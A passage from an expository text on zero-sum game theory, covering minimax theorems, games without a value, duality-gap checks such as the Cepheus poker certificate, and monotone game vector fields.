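This is smallest at x = ½, where it equals ¼, so the min-max value is ¼. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser copies the number, so ψ(y) = 0 for every y and the max-min value is 0. Quasi-concavity in y is the condition that fails. For x = ½, the maximiser gets at least ¼ only at y = 0 and y = 1, and those two points do not form a convex set.

Sion's own example shows why semicontinuity matters for payoffs that are only quasi-convex and quasi-concave. Both players again choose from 0 to 1. The payment f(x, y) is 0 if x = 0 and y < ½, or if x = 1 and y ≥ ½, and it is 1 otherwise. A minimiser who knows y can always pay 0, by choosing x = 0 if y < ½ and x = 1 if y ≥ ½. A maximiser who knows x can always receive 1. The max-min value is therefore 0 and the min-max value is 1. The function f is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x and quasi-concave in y, but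 it is not upper semicontinuous in y when x = 1.

The problem comes from the single point x = 1, y = ½. When x = 1, the payment is 1 for every y below ½ but drops to 0 at y = ½, so it is not upper semicontinuous in y. If the payment at that point were 1 instead, the maximiser could choose y = ½ and receive 1 whatever the minimiser did, and both values would be 1.

### Restoring the value by mixing

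Mixing closes the gap in the (x − y)² game, as it did in matching pennies. Let the maximiser choose 0 and 1 with probability ½ each. Against any x the expected payment is

½x² + ½(1 − x)² = (x − ½)² + ¼,

which is never less than ¼. The minimiser can hold the payment to ¼ by choosing x = ½, with no mixing at all. The value is therefore ¼, and these two strategies form a saddle point of the mixed game.

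Only the maximiser needed to mix, because the payoff is convex in x. The average of a convex function's values at several points is at least its value at the average point, so the minimiser can replace any mixture with its average without raising the expected payment, whatever the maximiser does.

*Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-off* (Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, 1949) proves a general theorem about such games. Let X be a compact convex set of dimension n, let Y be any set, and let f be bounded, and continuous and convex in x for each y. Then the value of the mixed game is the min-max value in pure strategies, and the minimiser has an optimal pure strategy. The maximiser can get arbitrarily close to the value by mixing at most n + 1 actions. If Y is also compact and f is continuous in y, some mixture of at most n + 1 actions is exactly optimal. In the (x − y)² game, n is 1 and the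 maximiser mixes two actions. If the minimiser's optimal pure strategies form a set of dimension p, the bound falls to n − p + 1. If f is strictly convex in x, so that its graph contains no straight segments, and the maximiser has an exactly optimal mixture, the minimiser's optimal strategy is unique.

The theorem also gives a way to compute the solution when the payment depends only on the difference x − y. Suppose f(x, y) = g(x − y) on the unit square, where g is strictly convex and is smaller at 0 than at −1 or 1. The minimiser chooses the number a at which the replies y = 0 and y = 1 give the same payment, so g(a) = g(a − 1), and this payment is the value of the game. The maximiser randomises between 0 and 1 with probabilities that make the slope of the expected payment zero at x = a, so the minimiser cannot do better by choosing another number. For example, suppose the payment is 4(x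 − y)² when x > y and (x − y)² otherwise. Then 4a² = (1 − a)², so a = ⅓ and the value is 4/9. The slopes at a are 8/3 against y = 0 and −4/3 against y = 1, so the maximiser chooses 0 with probability ⅓ and 1 with probability ⅔.

Bohnenblust and colleagues also applied their result to matrix games. Expected payoffs are linear in a mixed strategy and therefore convex, so a player whose opponent has m actions never needs to mix more than m of their own. The guesser in the card game has five plans but needs only three, because there are three cards.

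Without convexity, both players may need mixed strategies, which can be any probability distributions over their sets of actions. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that if both sets of actions are compact and f is jointly continuous in x and y, the game has a value in mixed strategies and each player has an optimal one. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of f beyond continuity, so it covers smooth nonconvex payoffs.

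Glicksberg's proof maps each pair of mixtures to the set of all pairs of best replies to them. This set is convex, because any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. Kakutani's theorem gives conditions under which a map from points to convex sets sends some point to a set that contains it. Such a point here is a pair of mixtures that are best replies to each other, and therefore a saddle point. Kakutani proved his theorem for n-dimensional space, and Glicksberg extended it to cover the mixtures over an interval, which form an infinite-dimensional set.

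The optimal mixtures in Glicksberg's theorem can involve infinitely many pure strategies. Bohnenblust and colleagues report that Melvin Dresher found that both players have finite optimal mixtures whenever the payoff on the unit square is a polynomial. They also report that David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick found a continuous payoff for which each player's only optimal strategy uses every number in the interval from 0 to 1.

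### Games that have no value even with mixing

Glicksberg's theorem requires both compactness and continuity. The larger number game shows how existence can fail without compactness. Each player names a positive integer, and the payment is 1 if the maximiser's number is at least as large as the minimiser's and 0 otherwise. For any mixture the maximiser announces and any ε > 0, the minimiser can name a number so large that the maximiser's number reaches it with probability less than ε. The max-min value is therefore 0. By the same reasoning, the min-max value is 1, so the game has no saddle point even in mixed strategies.

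Capping the numbers does not help predict the outcome of the uncapped game. If no number may exceed a million, the game is a matrix game, and the maximiser can always win by naming a million because the maximiser wins ties. The value is therefore 1, but it would be 0 if the minimiser won ties. In the uncapped game, the tie rule makes no difference.

Holzman proved that the larger number game is the only such obstacle in games that always end with one winner and one loser. Such a game and all the smaller games formed by restricting the players' actions each have equal max-min and min-max values in mixed strategies exactly when none of them is a copy of the larger number game.

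The discontinuous example that textbooks usually give is due to Sion and Philip Wolfe, who published it in 1957. Both players choose a number between 0 and 1, and the payment is

- 1 if x < y or x > y + ½;
- 0 if x = y or x = y + ½;
- −1 if y < x < y + ½.

The minimiser wins by naming the larger number, but only if the difference is less than ½. Aspect and Ewerhart describe the game as a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their forces between two battlefields and one commander has a head start.

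With mixed strategies, the max-min value is 1/3 and the min-max value is 3/7. The maximiser can guarantee a payoff of at least 1/3 by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with probability 1/3 each. Against this mixture, the payoff is 2/3 if the minimiser chooses x = 0 and 1/3 for every other x. The minimiser can guarantee a payoff of at most 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

Neither player can do better. For the maximiser, let a be the probability that their number is below ½. If the minimiser replies with x = 1, the expected payment is at most a. By replying with a number just below ½ instead, the minimiser can bring the expected payment as close as they like to 1 − 2a. The first reply keeps the payment to at most 1/3 when a ≤ 1/3, and the second can bring it below 1/3 when a > 1/3. So no mixture guarantees the maximiser more than 1/3.

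For the minimiser's side, we consider three replies by the maximiser: 0, a number just below ½, and 1. The table gives the payment for each and their average with weights 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

| Minimiser's number | y = 0 | y just below ½ | y = 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/7 |
| Between 0 and ½ | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| ½ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5/7 |
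| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

The weighted average is never below 3/7, so against any mixture at least one of the three replies earns the maximiser 3/7, or as near to it as they like. This calculation assumes that the maximiser's number just below ½ is above nearly all the numbers below ½ that the minimiser might choose, which the maximiser can ensure only after learning the minimiser's mixture. If the maximiser had to announce the same weights and a definite number first, the minimiser could pick a number still closer to ½ from below, and the average payment would fall to 1/7.

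Restricting both players to a fine grid gives a matrix game, which has a value, but this does not settle the original game because the value depends on how the grid is chosen. Aspect and Ewerhart found that the value is always 2/5 if the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps, at least four, and 3/7 if the number of steps is odd and at least five. A grid with an odd number of steps has no points with x = y + ½ exactly, so they also tried three ways of putting the missing draws back. These gave values of 1/3, 2/5 and ½, and ½ is above even the min-max value of the original game. The values of a sequence of finite games can therefore converge to a number that one would not expect from what either player can guarantee in the infinite game.

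Whether the game has a value depends on fine details of its rules. Aspect and Ewerhart replaced the ½ in the payoff with another number α. The game then has value 1/3 for every α between ½ and 1, and value ½ for every α between 1/3 and ½. Changing how draws are scored also gives the game a value. If every draw counts as a win for the maximiser, the maximiser always earns 1 by choosing y = 1, so the value is 1. If every draw counts as a win for the minimiser, the value is 0. The minimiser guarantees this value by choosing ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the maximiser by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

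### Which theorem applies

1. If both players have finitely many actions, von Neumann's theorem gives a saddle point in mixed strategies.
2. If only one player has finitely many actions, the two values in mixed strategies are still equal, by a 1945 theorem of Abraham Wald that Frenk and colleagues include in their chain. The player with finitely many actions has an optimal mixture when the value is finite, but the other player may not.
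3. If X and Y are convex and f is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y, check semicontinuity and then use Sion's theorem. One compact set makes the values equal, and two give a saddle point without mixing.
4. If f is bounded, continuous and convex in x on a finite-dimensional compact convex set X, but not quasi-concave in y, use the theorem of Bohnenblust and colleagues. Only the maximiser needs to mix. If f is instead concave in y, the same theorem applies with the roles exchanged, and only the minimiser needs to mix.
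5. If f is continuous and both sets are compact, but f has no useful shape in either variable, Glicksberg's theorem gives a saddle point in mixed strategies.
6. If none of these conditions holds, a saddle point may still exist, and one has to compare the two guarantees directly. In the Lagrangian game with payoff x² + λ(1 − x), neither player's set is bounded, yet (1, 2) is a saddle point.

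## Checking whether a proposed pair of strategies is a saddle point

Most existence theorems guarantee a saddle point without giving a way to find it. A candidate may come from a calculation, a computer program or a guess, and the check is the same in each case. Checking a candidate is usually much easier than finding a saddle point.

### The duality gap

For any pair (x, y), the payment lies between the two players' guarantees:

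ψ(y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ φ(x).

Here φ(x) is the most the minimiser might pay after choosing x, and ψ(y) is the least the maximiser might receive after choosing y. The *duality gap* of the pair is the difference between them,

gap(x, y) = φ(x) − ψ(y) = max over y' of f(x, y') − min over x' of f(x', y).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when f(x, y) equals both φ(x) and ψ(y). These two equalities are equivalent to the saddle inequalities, so a pair is a saddle point exactly when its gap is zero.

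To see what this requires of each player, write v for the min-max value and u for the max-min value, and suppose both are finite. Then

gap(x, y) = (φ(x) − v) + (v − u) + (u − ψ(y)).

None of the three brackets can be negative, because v is the infimum of φ, u is the supremum of ψ, and u never exceeds v. Their sum is therefore zero exactly when each of them is zero. This gives a short proof of the earlier result that (x*, y*) is a saddle point exactly when x* attains the min-max value, y* attains the max-min value, and the two values are equal.

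All three conditions are necessary. In matching pennies without mixing, every action attains its player's best guarantee, but the values are 1 and −1, so every cell of the table has a gap of 2. Rockafellar notes in *Saddle-Points and Convex Analysis* that equal values are not enough either, because in the game with payment e^(−x), the gap is e^(−x), which never reaches zero.

The gap also splits at the actual payment:

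gap(x, y) = (φ(x) − f(x, y)) + (f(x, y) − ψ(y)).

The first bracket is the most the maximiser could gain by changing strategy alone, and the second is the most the minimiser could gain. A pair with a gap of ε is therefore an ε-equilibrium, and any ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε. If the game has a value, it lies between ψ(y) and φ(x), so when the gap is ε, each player's guarantee is within ε of the best possible.

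Papers report several versions of this measure. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines *exploitability* as half the gap, which is a perfect opponent's average winnings when playing each role half the time. *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses the most that either player could gain by changing strategy alone, which lies between half the gap and the whole gap.

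### Checking a matrix game

In a matrix game only the pure actions need checking, because no mixture does better than the best action in it. For a table with m rows and n columns, the check compares m row payoffs and n column payoffs:

gap(x, y) = (largest entry of Ax) − (smallest entry of yᵀA).

Raghavan states that the gap is zero exactly when some number v is at least as large as every row payoff and no larger than any column payoff. He also notes that if the payoffs are rational, then the value is rational and some optimal pair has rational probabilities. One can therefore confirm such a solution without rounding error.

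In the card-guessing game, the hider's guarantee is the smallest expected number of guesses over the five plans.

| Hider's probabilities for cards 1, 2, 3 | a | b | c | d | e | ψ(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 2 | 9/5 | 9/5 | 9/5 | 2 | **9/5** |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 5/3 | 2 | 2 | **5/3** |

The guesser's guarantee is the largest expected number over the three cards.

| Guesser's strategy | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | φ(x) |
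|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, d with probabilities 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 9/5 | 9/5 | 9/5 | **9/5** |
| Always c (guess 2 first) | 2 | 1 | 2 | **2** |

The strategies in the top rows of the two tables have a gap of 0, which confirms that they form a saddle point. The strategies in the bottom rows have a gap of 2 − 5/3 = 1/3.

The expected payment for the bottom pair is 5/3. The guesser cannot gain by changing plan, while the hider could gain 1/3 by always picking card 1 or card 3. Even so, both players' strategies are suboptimal. Always using c has a gap of 1/5 when paired with the optimal hider, and hiding evenly has a gap of 2/15 when paired with the optimal guesser. Each gap is the amount by which that strategy's guarantee is worse than the value, and the two gaps add up to 1/3.

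### The support test

We can also check a matrix game by looking at which actions the players use. The payment f(x, y) is the average of the row payoffs, weighted by the probabilities in y. An average equals the largest of its terms only if all the weight is on terms of that size. The same argument applies to the columns, so (x, y) is a saddle point exactly when there is a number v such that

- every row in the support of y pays exactly v against x, and every other row pays at most v;
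- every column in the support of x costs exactly v against y, and every other column costs at least v.

The optimal pair above passes, since the unused plans a and e cost more than the three in use.

A common mistake is to equalise the payoffs of the actions in use without checking the unused ones. Suppose the hider picks card 1 or card 3 with equal probability, and the guesser counts up from 1 (plan a) or down from 3 (plan e) with equal probability. Both cards then take 2 guesses on average, and so do both plans. This pair is not a saddle point, because the hider never picks card 2 and the unused plan b, which tries 1 and then 3, takes only 3/2 guesses on average. The gap is 2 − 3/2 = ½.

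Testing a strategy only against an optimal opponent is also a mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, every action earns zero on average against an opponent who mixes evenly, so a player who always shows rock breaks even against that opponent but loses every round to one who always shows paper. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of error in poker. A player may choose an action that loses money even against a perfect opponent, or may choose suitable actions with the wrong frequencies. The benchmark measures how much a program wins or loses against one fixed, near-optimal strategy, so it detects only the first kind of error.

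### A test that uses slopes

If the players choose from a continuous range, we can't check their actions one by one. But if f is differentiable and convex-concave and the sets X and Y are convex, the slopes of f at the proposed point are enough to determine whether it is a saddle point.

Write z for the pair (x, y), and let

F(z) = (gradient of f in x, minus the gradient of f in y).

This is the *game vector field*. Each player improves their own result by moving against their own part of F. The pair z* = (x*, y*) is a saddle point exactly when

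F(z*) · (z − z*) ≥ 0 for every allowed z.

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The condition is a *variational inequality*.

To prove the inequality, suppose first that z* is a saddle point, and take any other x in X. Since X is convex, the minimiser can move a short way from x* towards x. If the payment had a negative slope in that direction, a short enough step would lower it, which is impossible at a saddle point. The minimiser's part of the sum is therefore at least zero. The same argument applies to the maximiser with the sign reversed, and adding the two parts gives the inequality.

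Now suppose the inequality holds. Setting y = y* leaves only the minimiser's part, so the slope of f(·, y*) at x* towards any allowed x is at least zero. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so f(x, y*) ≥ f(x*, y*), which is the first saddle inequality. Setting x = x* and using concavity in y gives the second, f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*).

If z* is in the interior of the allowed set, the players can move in every direction and also in the opposite one. The inequality then holds only if F(z*) = 0, so both gradients are zero. On the boundary they need not be. Let f(x, y) = x + y, with x and y between 0 and 1. The minimiser wants x as small as possible and the maximiser wants y as large as possible, so the saddle point is (0, 1). The gradient of f there is (1, 1), as it is everywhere. The test still works, because F = (1, −1) and

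F · (z − z*) = x − (y − 1) = x + (1 − y),

which is never negative on the square. Someone who looked only for points with a zero gradient would conclude that this game has no solution.

Rockafellar's 1968 lectures, *Convex Functions, Monotone Operators and Variational Inequalities*, describe the boundary case geometrically. The vector −F(z*), the direction in which the players want to move, must point out of the allowed set and be *normal* to it at z*, meaning that it makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction that stays inside the set.

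The same test, applied to a Lagrangian, gives the standard conditions for a constrained minimum. For example, the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ −1 has the Lagrangian x² + λ(−1 − x) with λ ≥ 0, and its solution is x = 0 and λ = 0. The slope in x is zero there. The slope in λ is −1, so the maximiser would gain by reducing λ, but λ cannot go below zero. In general, the gradient in x must be zero, and each constraint must either hold with equality or have a multiplier of zero. These are the *Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which Rockafellar derives in the same lectures. The support test has the same structure, with probabilities in place of multipliers, because an action may do worse than v only if its probability is zero.

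The proof that the test is sufficient uses convexity and concavity, and without them a point can pass the test without being a saddle point. For example, the payoff (x − y)² on the unit square has zero gradient wherever x = y, so the point x = y = ½ passes. But the maximiser can raise the payoff from 0 to ¼ by moving to 0 or 1.

The game vector field also gives an upper limit on the gap of a pair that fails the test. For a differentiable convex-concave f, the tangent argument shows that

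gap(z) ≤ max over z' of F(z) · (z − z').

The right-hand side is linear in z', so its maximum over a square or any other polytope can be found by comparing its values at the corners. If f is bilinear, the two sides are equal. Otherwise the bound can be much larger than the gap. For example, f(x, y) = x² + xy − y² with x and y between −1 and 1 has its saddle point at (0, 0). At (0.1, 0) the gap is 0.0125, while the bound is 0.32.

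### What a small gap does not establish

Computer solutions usually have a gap that is small but not zero, and it is tempting to conclude that the strategies are close to optimal ones. Let f(x, y) = δxy, where x and y lie between −1 and 1 and δ is a small positive number. The only saddle point is (0, 0). Since φ(x) = δ|x| and ψ(y) = −δ|y|, the gap is

gap(x, y) = δ(|x| + |y|).

With δ = 0.001, the corner (1, 1) has a gap of only 0.002, although no allowed point is further from the solution.

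Dividing the gap by the range of the payoffs reveals the problem in this example, because the payoffs vary only from −0.001 to 0.001, but it does not help in general. Suppose each player also chooses a second number between −1 and 1, and the payoff is δx₁y₁ + x₂y₂. The payoffs now range from −1.001 to 1.001, but the pair with x₁ = y₁ = 1 and x₂ = y₂ = 0 still has a gap of 0.002 and is far from the only saddle point.

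If f is continuous and both sets are compact, the gap is a continuous function of the pair, and pairs whose gaps shrink to zero approach the set of saddle points. How close a pair with a given gap must be to that set depends on f. Without compactness, there may be no saddle points to approach, as in the e^(−x) game.

A small gap is enough for a player who wants a good guarantee, because the gap limits how much they can lose relative to the game's value. But it is weak evidence that the proposed probabilities are close to the optimal ones.

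### Certifying a solution of poker

The best-known use of the gap on a very large game is the solution of heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced it in January 2015. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives an extended account.

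Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries between hands. It has too many pure strategies to list. Even Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶. But computing the gap between the two players' best-response values doesn't require such a list. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces a single-player decision problem. A program can solve it by working backwards from the end of the game, weighting the opponent's possible hands by how likely they are and keeping the best action at each decision point. Researchers long thought this was impractical for a game as large as limit hold'em, until a faster method appeared in 2011.

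The team computed their strategy, Cepheus, in 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, using 900 core-years of processor time. Its exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. The dealer's strategy guarantees at least 87.7 thousandths per hand, and the other player's strategy limits the dealer to 89.7. The gap is the difference between these bounds, about 2 thousandths, which is twice the exploitability. The positive lower bound also proves that the game favours the dealer, as players had long believed.

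The team called the game "essentially" solved because the gap was not zero. Their threshold was an exploitability of one thousandth of a big blind per hand. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years (about 61 million hands), and always making the best possible reply to Cepheus. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so a player winning at the threshold rate would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after all those hands.

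The check mattered because theory did not fully cover the method. The standard algorithm returns the average of the strategies from all its rounds. The team had noticed in experiments that the latest strategy's exploitability also tended towards zero, so they measured both strategies and kept the latest one because it was less exploitable.

The team also used Cepheus to show how little we can learn about a program's exploitability from match results. The table gives each older program's exploitability and its average loss to Cepheus, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

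| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost slightly less to Cepheus than Polaris 2008 did, but an opponent that exploited each program perfectly would win almost twice as much from Hyperborean as from Polaris. Hyperborean's makers had solved a simplified version of the game in separate pieces, a method with no guarantee for the full game. A professional aims to win about 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a weaker player, and all but one of these programs could lose at least twice that to a perfect opponent.

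The certificate gives less information about how to play. As dealer, Cepheus opens by calling only 0.06 per cent of the time, and the team took this as support for the common advice to raise or fold. But they add that other equilibria may involve different play. Strategies with a small gap may also differ somewhat from every equilibrium, particularly where the choice hardly affects the expected winnings.

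### Checks on other large games

Since then, exact checks have become practical for more games. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that compute exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They used these programs to compare learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs and found that algorithms built on established game-theoretic methods did no better than generic ones that researchers had often dismissed. They partly attribute this dismissal to the earlier reliance on matches between programs, whose results are hard to interpret when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

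Some solvers can calculate an upper bound on the gap from their own records. A player's *regret* is how much better the best single strategy would have done over all the rounds so far than the strategies the player used. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' total regret gives an upper bound on the gap of their average strategies at every step. Li and Huang extended this kind of bound to games that are not zero-sum, where regret alone is not enough. On their version of Leduc hold'em, an exact check took 0.15 milliseconds, less than half as long as one round of training, so using the bound saved no time.

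No-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, is far larger, with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that the programs Libratus and DeepStack defeated professional players at it. Those victories show that the programs are very strong, but they don't establish an upper bound on how exploitable the programs are.

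Researchers can still look for weaknesses with a *local best response*, a simple opponent that knows the strategy under test and can calculate how likely each hidden hand is. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) uses one for no-limit hold'em. In that study, the opponent checks or calls through the first two betting rounds. After that, it considers folding, calling, betting the size of the pot or betting everything, and values each option as if nobody would bet again. Its winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win, so large winnings prove that the strategy is weak. The strategy may still be weak if the winnings are small, because an opponent with more options might win much more.

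## Why a saddle point is not a minimum

A *local minimum* of f is a point where f is no higher than at any allowed point nearby. Most optimisation methods look for local minima, but the solution of a game is a saddle point, which is usually not a local minimum. A saddle point (x*, y*) is a local minimum of f only if f(x*, y) is constant for y near y*.

A saddle point (x*, y*) is a local minimum of f only if f(x*, y) does not vary with y near y*. At a saddle point, f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) for every y, because the maximiser has chosen y* to make f as large as possible given x*. At a local minimum, f(x*, y) ≥ f(x*, y*) for every y near y*. If both conditions hold, the two sides are equal for every y near y*. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, a saddle point is a local maximum only if f(x, y*) does not vary with x near x*.

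For the degenerate payoff f(x, y) = x², every pair (0, y) is both a saddle point and a minimum, because the maximiser's choice never affects the payoff. *Online Learning* (2019) uses payoffs that, like this one, depend on x alone to show that saddle-point problems include ordinary convex minimisation. However, a saddle point (x*, y*) need not be a minimum even if f(x*, y) is constant in y. If f(x, y) = xy, where x and y can be any numbers, then f(0, y) = 0 for every y, but the saddle point (0, 0) is not a local minimum because f(t, −t) = −t² is negative for every nonzero t.

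Minimising f over both variables is a different problem from solving the game. The value of matching pennies is 0, but the lowest payment is −1, for example when the minimiser shows heads and the maximiser shows tails. The minimiser can count on this result only if the maximiser cooperates, and a maximiser who expected heads would show heads too.

Minimising the sum of the players' losses does not identify saddle points either. The minimiser's loss is f and the maximiser's is −f, so the sum is zero for every pair of strategies, and every pair minimises it. When players partly share interests, a lower sum means a better outcome for them as a group, but in a zero-sum game no outcome is better for the group than any other.

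### A family of quadratic payoffs

Many of the differences between games and minimisation already appear in the payoffs

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y², with a ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0,

where x and y can be any numbers. The number a determines how sharply f curves upwards in the minimiser's variable, and c how sharply it curves downwards in the maximiser's. The number b determines how much each player's choice affects the slope that the other faces. These payoffs are convex-concave and have zero gradient at the origin, so (0, 0) is a saddle point.

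The *Hessian* of f is the table of its second derivatives, which here has rows (a, b) and (b, −c). Its determinant is

−ac − b²,

which is never positive. If the determinant is negative, the surface curves up in some direction and down in another, so the origin is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The determinant is zero only if b is zero and at least one of a and c is also zero. The payoff then depends on at most one player's variable, as x² does.

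The payoff x² − y² has a = c = 2 and b = 0. From the origin, its surface rises in both directions along the x-axis, falls in both directions along the y-axis, and stays level along the diagonals y = x and y = −x.

The surface of xy, where a = c = 0 and b = 1, is level along both axes instead. It rises in both directions along the diagonal y = x and falls in both directions along y = −x. Since

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²,

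it has the same shape as the surface of x² − y², turned by 45 degrees and half as steep.

The games x² − y² and xy are nevertheless very different, because each player can move only parallel to their own axis. In x² − y², zero is the best choice for each player whatever the other does. In xy, the minimiser wants x to have the opposite sign to y. At the origin, neither player can change the payment by moving alone, and it falls only if both move at once, one to a positive number and the other to a negative number.

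### A saddle shape that is not a solution

The payoff −x² + y² is outside the family, since it is concave in x and convex in y. Its surface is that of x² − y² turned by 90 degrees, and its Hessian has the same determinant, −4. Calculus textbooks call the origin a saddle point of both surfaces, but the origin does not solve the game with payoff −x² + y². From there, the minimiser can lower the payment by moving x in either direction, and the maximiser can raise it by moving y in either direction.

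Suppose that x and y must lie between −1 and 1. Then φ(x) = 1 − x² and ψ(y) = y² − 1, so the duality gap is

gap(x, y) = 2 − x² − y².

The gap is largest at the origin, where it equals 2, and it is zero at the four corners of the square. The corners are therefore the saddle points of this game, although the surface is not saddle-shaped there. At (1, 1), for example, the gradient is (−2, 2), so each player would benefit from increasing their own variable beyond 1, but the square does not allow it.

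### Monotonicity

To distinguish x² − y² from −x² + y², we have to take into account which player controls which variable. The game vector field F does this by reversing the sign of the maximiser's slope. For the quadratic family,

F(x, y) = (ax + by, −bx + cy).

The *Jacobian* of F is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with rows (a, b) and (−b, c). *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi et al., 2019) splits the Jacobian of any smooth game into the sum of a *symmetric* part and an *antisymmetric* part. Swapping rows and columns leaves the symmetric part unchanged and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part. Here the symmetric part has rows (a, 0) and (0, c), and the antisymmetric part has rows (0, b) and (−b, 0).

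The symmetric part determines whether F is *monotone*, which means that

(F(z) − F(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0 for every z and z′.

The gradient of a differentiable function is monotone exactly when the function is convex. With one variable, this is the familiar fact that the slope of a convex function never decreases. For the quadratic family, write (d, e) for z − z′. The left side is then

(ad + be)d + (−bd + ce)e = ad² + ce²,

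which is never negative. The terms in b cancel, so F is monotone however strongly the players' choices interact.

Rockafellar (1970), in *Monotone Operators Associated with Saddle-functions and Minimax Problems*, proved that every convex-concave payoff has this property. George Dantzig and Richard Cottle had already noticed it for quadratic payoffs. For a differentiable f, the proof uses four tangent inequalities. Since f is convex in x, any pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) satisfy

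f(x′, y) ≥ f(x, y) + (gradient of f in x at (x, y)) · (x′ − x).

Exchanging the two pairs gives a second inequality of this kind, and the convexity of −f in y gives two more. When we add all four, the values of f cancel, leaving the inequality that defines a monotone field.

Conversely, if a payoff f is smooth on convex sets of choices and F is monotone, then f is convex-concave. The table compares four payoffs at the origin.

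| Payoff | Determinant of Hessian | F | Diagonal of Jacobian | Solution of the game? | Minimum of f? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | (2x, 0) | 2, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| x² − y² | −4 | (2x, 2y) | 2, 2 | Yes | No |
| xy | −1 | (y, −x) | 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| −x² + y² | −4 | (−2x, −2y) | −2, −2 | No | No |

Rockafellar also points out that F depends on both f and how the players divide the variables. For example, if the minimiser controlled the sum u = x + y and the maximiser controlled the difference v = x − y, the payoff xy would become ¼u² − ¼v², and its field, (u/2, v/2), would have no antisymmetric part.

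### Why no single quantity measures both players' progress

A method that minimises a function can measure progress by the function's value. To do the same in a game, we would need a function P whose gradient is F, so that each player's improvement would also lower P. The Jacobian of a gradient is symmetric, because the order of differentiation in x and y does not matter for a smooth P. In the quadratic family this requires b = −b, so F is a gradient only if b is zero.

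In practice, the players can get caught in a short cycle. Suppose b is positive and each player can choose only s or −s, for some positive s. Then the terms (a/2)x² and (c/2)y² are constant, and only bxy changes.

1. From (s, s), the minimiser moves to x = −s, which lowers f by 2bs².
2. The maximiser moves to y = −s, which raises f by 2bs².
3. The minimiser moves back to x = s, which lowers f by 2bs².
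4. The maximiser moves back to y = s, which raises f by 2bs².

Every move improves the mover's result by the same amount, but the players end up back at (s, s), where they began. No quantity can fall with every improving move, because it would then have two different values at (s, s).

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, compare the min-max game with one where both players minimise the same f. There, every improving move lowers f, so a path of such moves can never return to a point it has left. They consider a case where f changes at a constant rate, up or down, along each player's variable. If both players minimise, the drop in f gives the length of the path so far, but if one of them maximises, f rises and falls, and its value is a poor guide to how far along the path the players are.

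Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced *potential games* in 1996. These games have a common measure of progress, the *potential function*, which changes by the same amount as a player's own loss whenever that player alone moves. Letcher and colleagues use xy to show that flipping the sign of one player's loss can remove the potential. If both players have loss xy, the field is (y, x) and xy is the potential. If the losses are xy and −xy, as in a zero-sum game, the field is (y, −x) and there is no potential.

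The origin is an equilibrium of both games. If the players share the loss xy, they can lower it by moving together from the origin, for instance to (1, −1). Letcher and colleagues therefore regard the origin as an undesirable outcome of the shared-loss game. In the zero-sum game, no joint move can benefit both players.

Some zero-sum games do have a potential. If b is zero, F is the gradient of

P(x, y) = (a/2)x² + (c/2)y²,

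which has a minimum at the origin. The saddle point is then a minimum of P, though not of f unless c is also zero. More generally, a two-player zero-sum game has a potential only if its payoff has the form g(x) − h(y), in which case g(x) + h(y) is one. Each player then faces a separate minimisation problem that the other cannot influence. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, reach a similar conclusion for games that are equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a game of common interest. If two players have finitely many strategies, such a game almost always gives each player a strategy that is strictly better than all the others, whatever the opponent does.

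The lack of a potential does not rule out every measure of progress. In the quadratic family,

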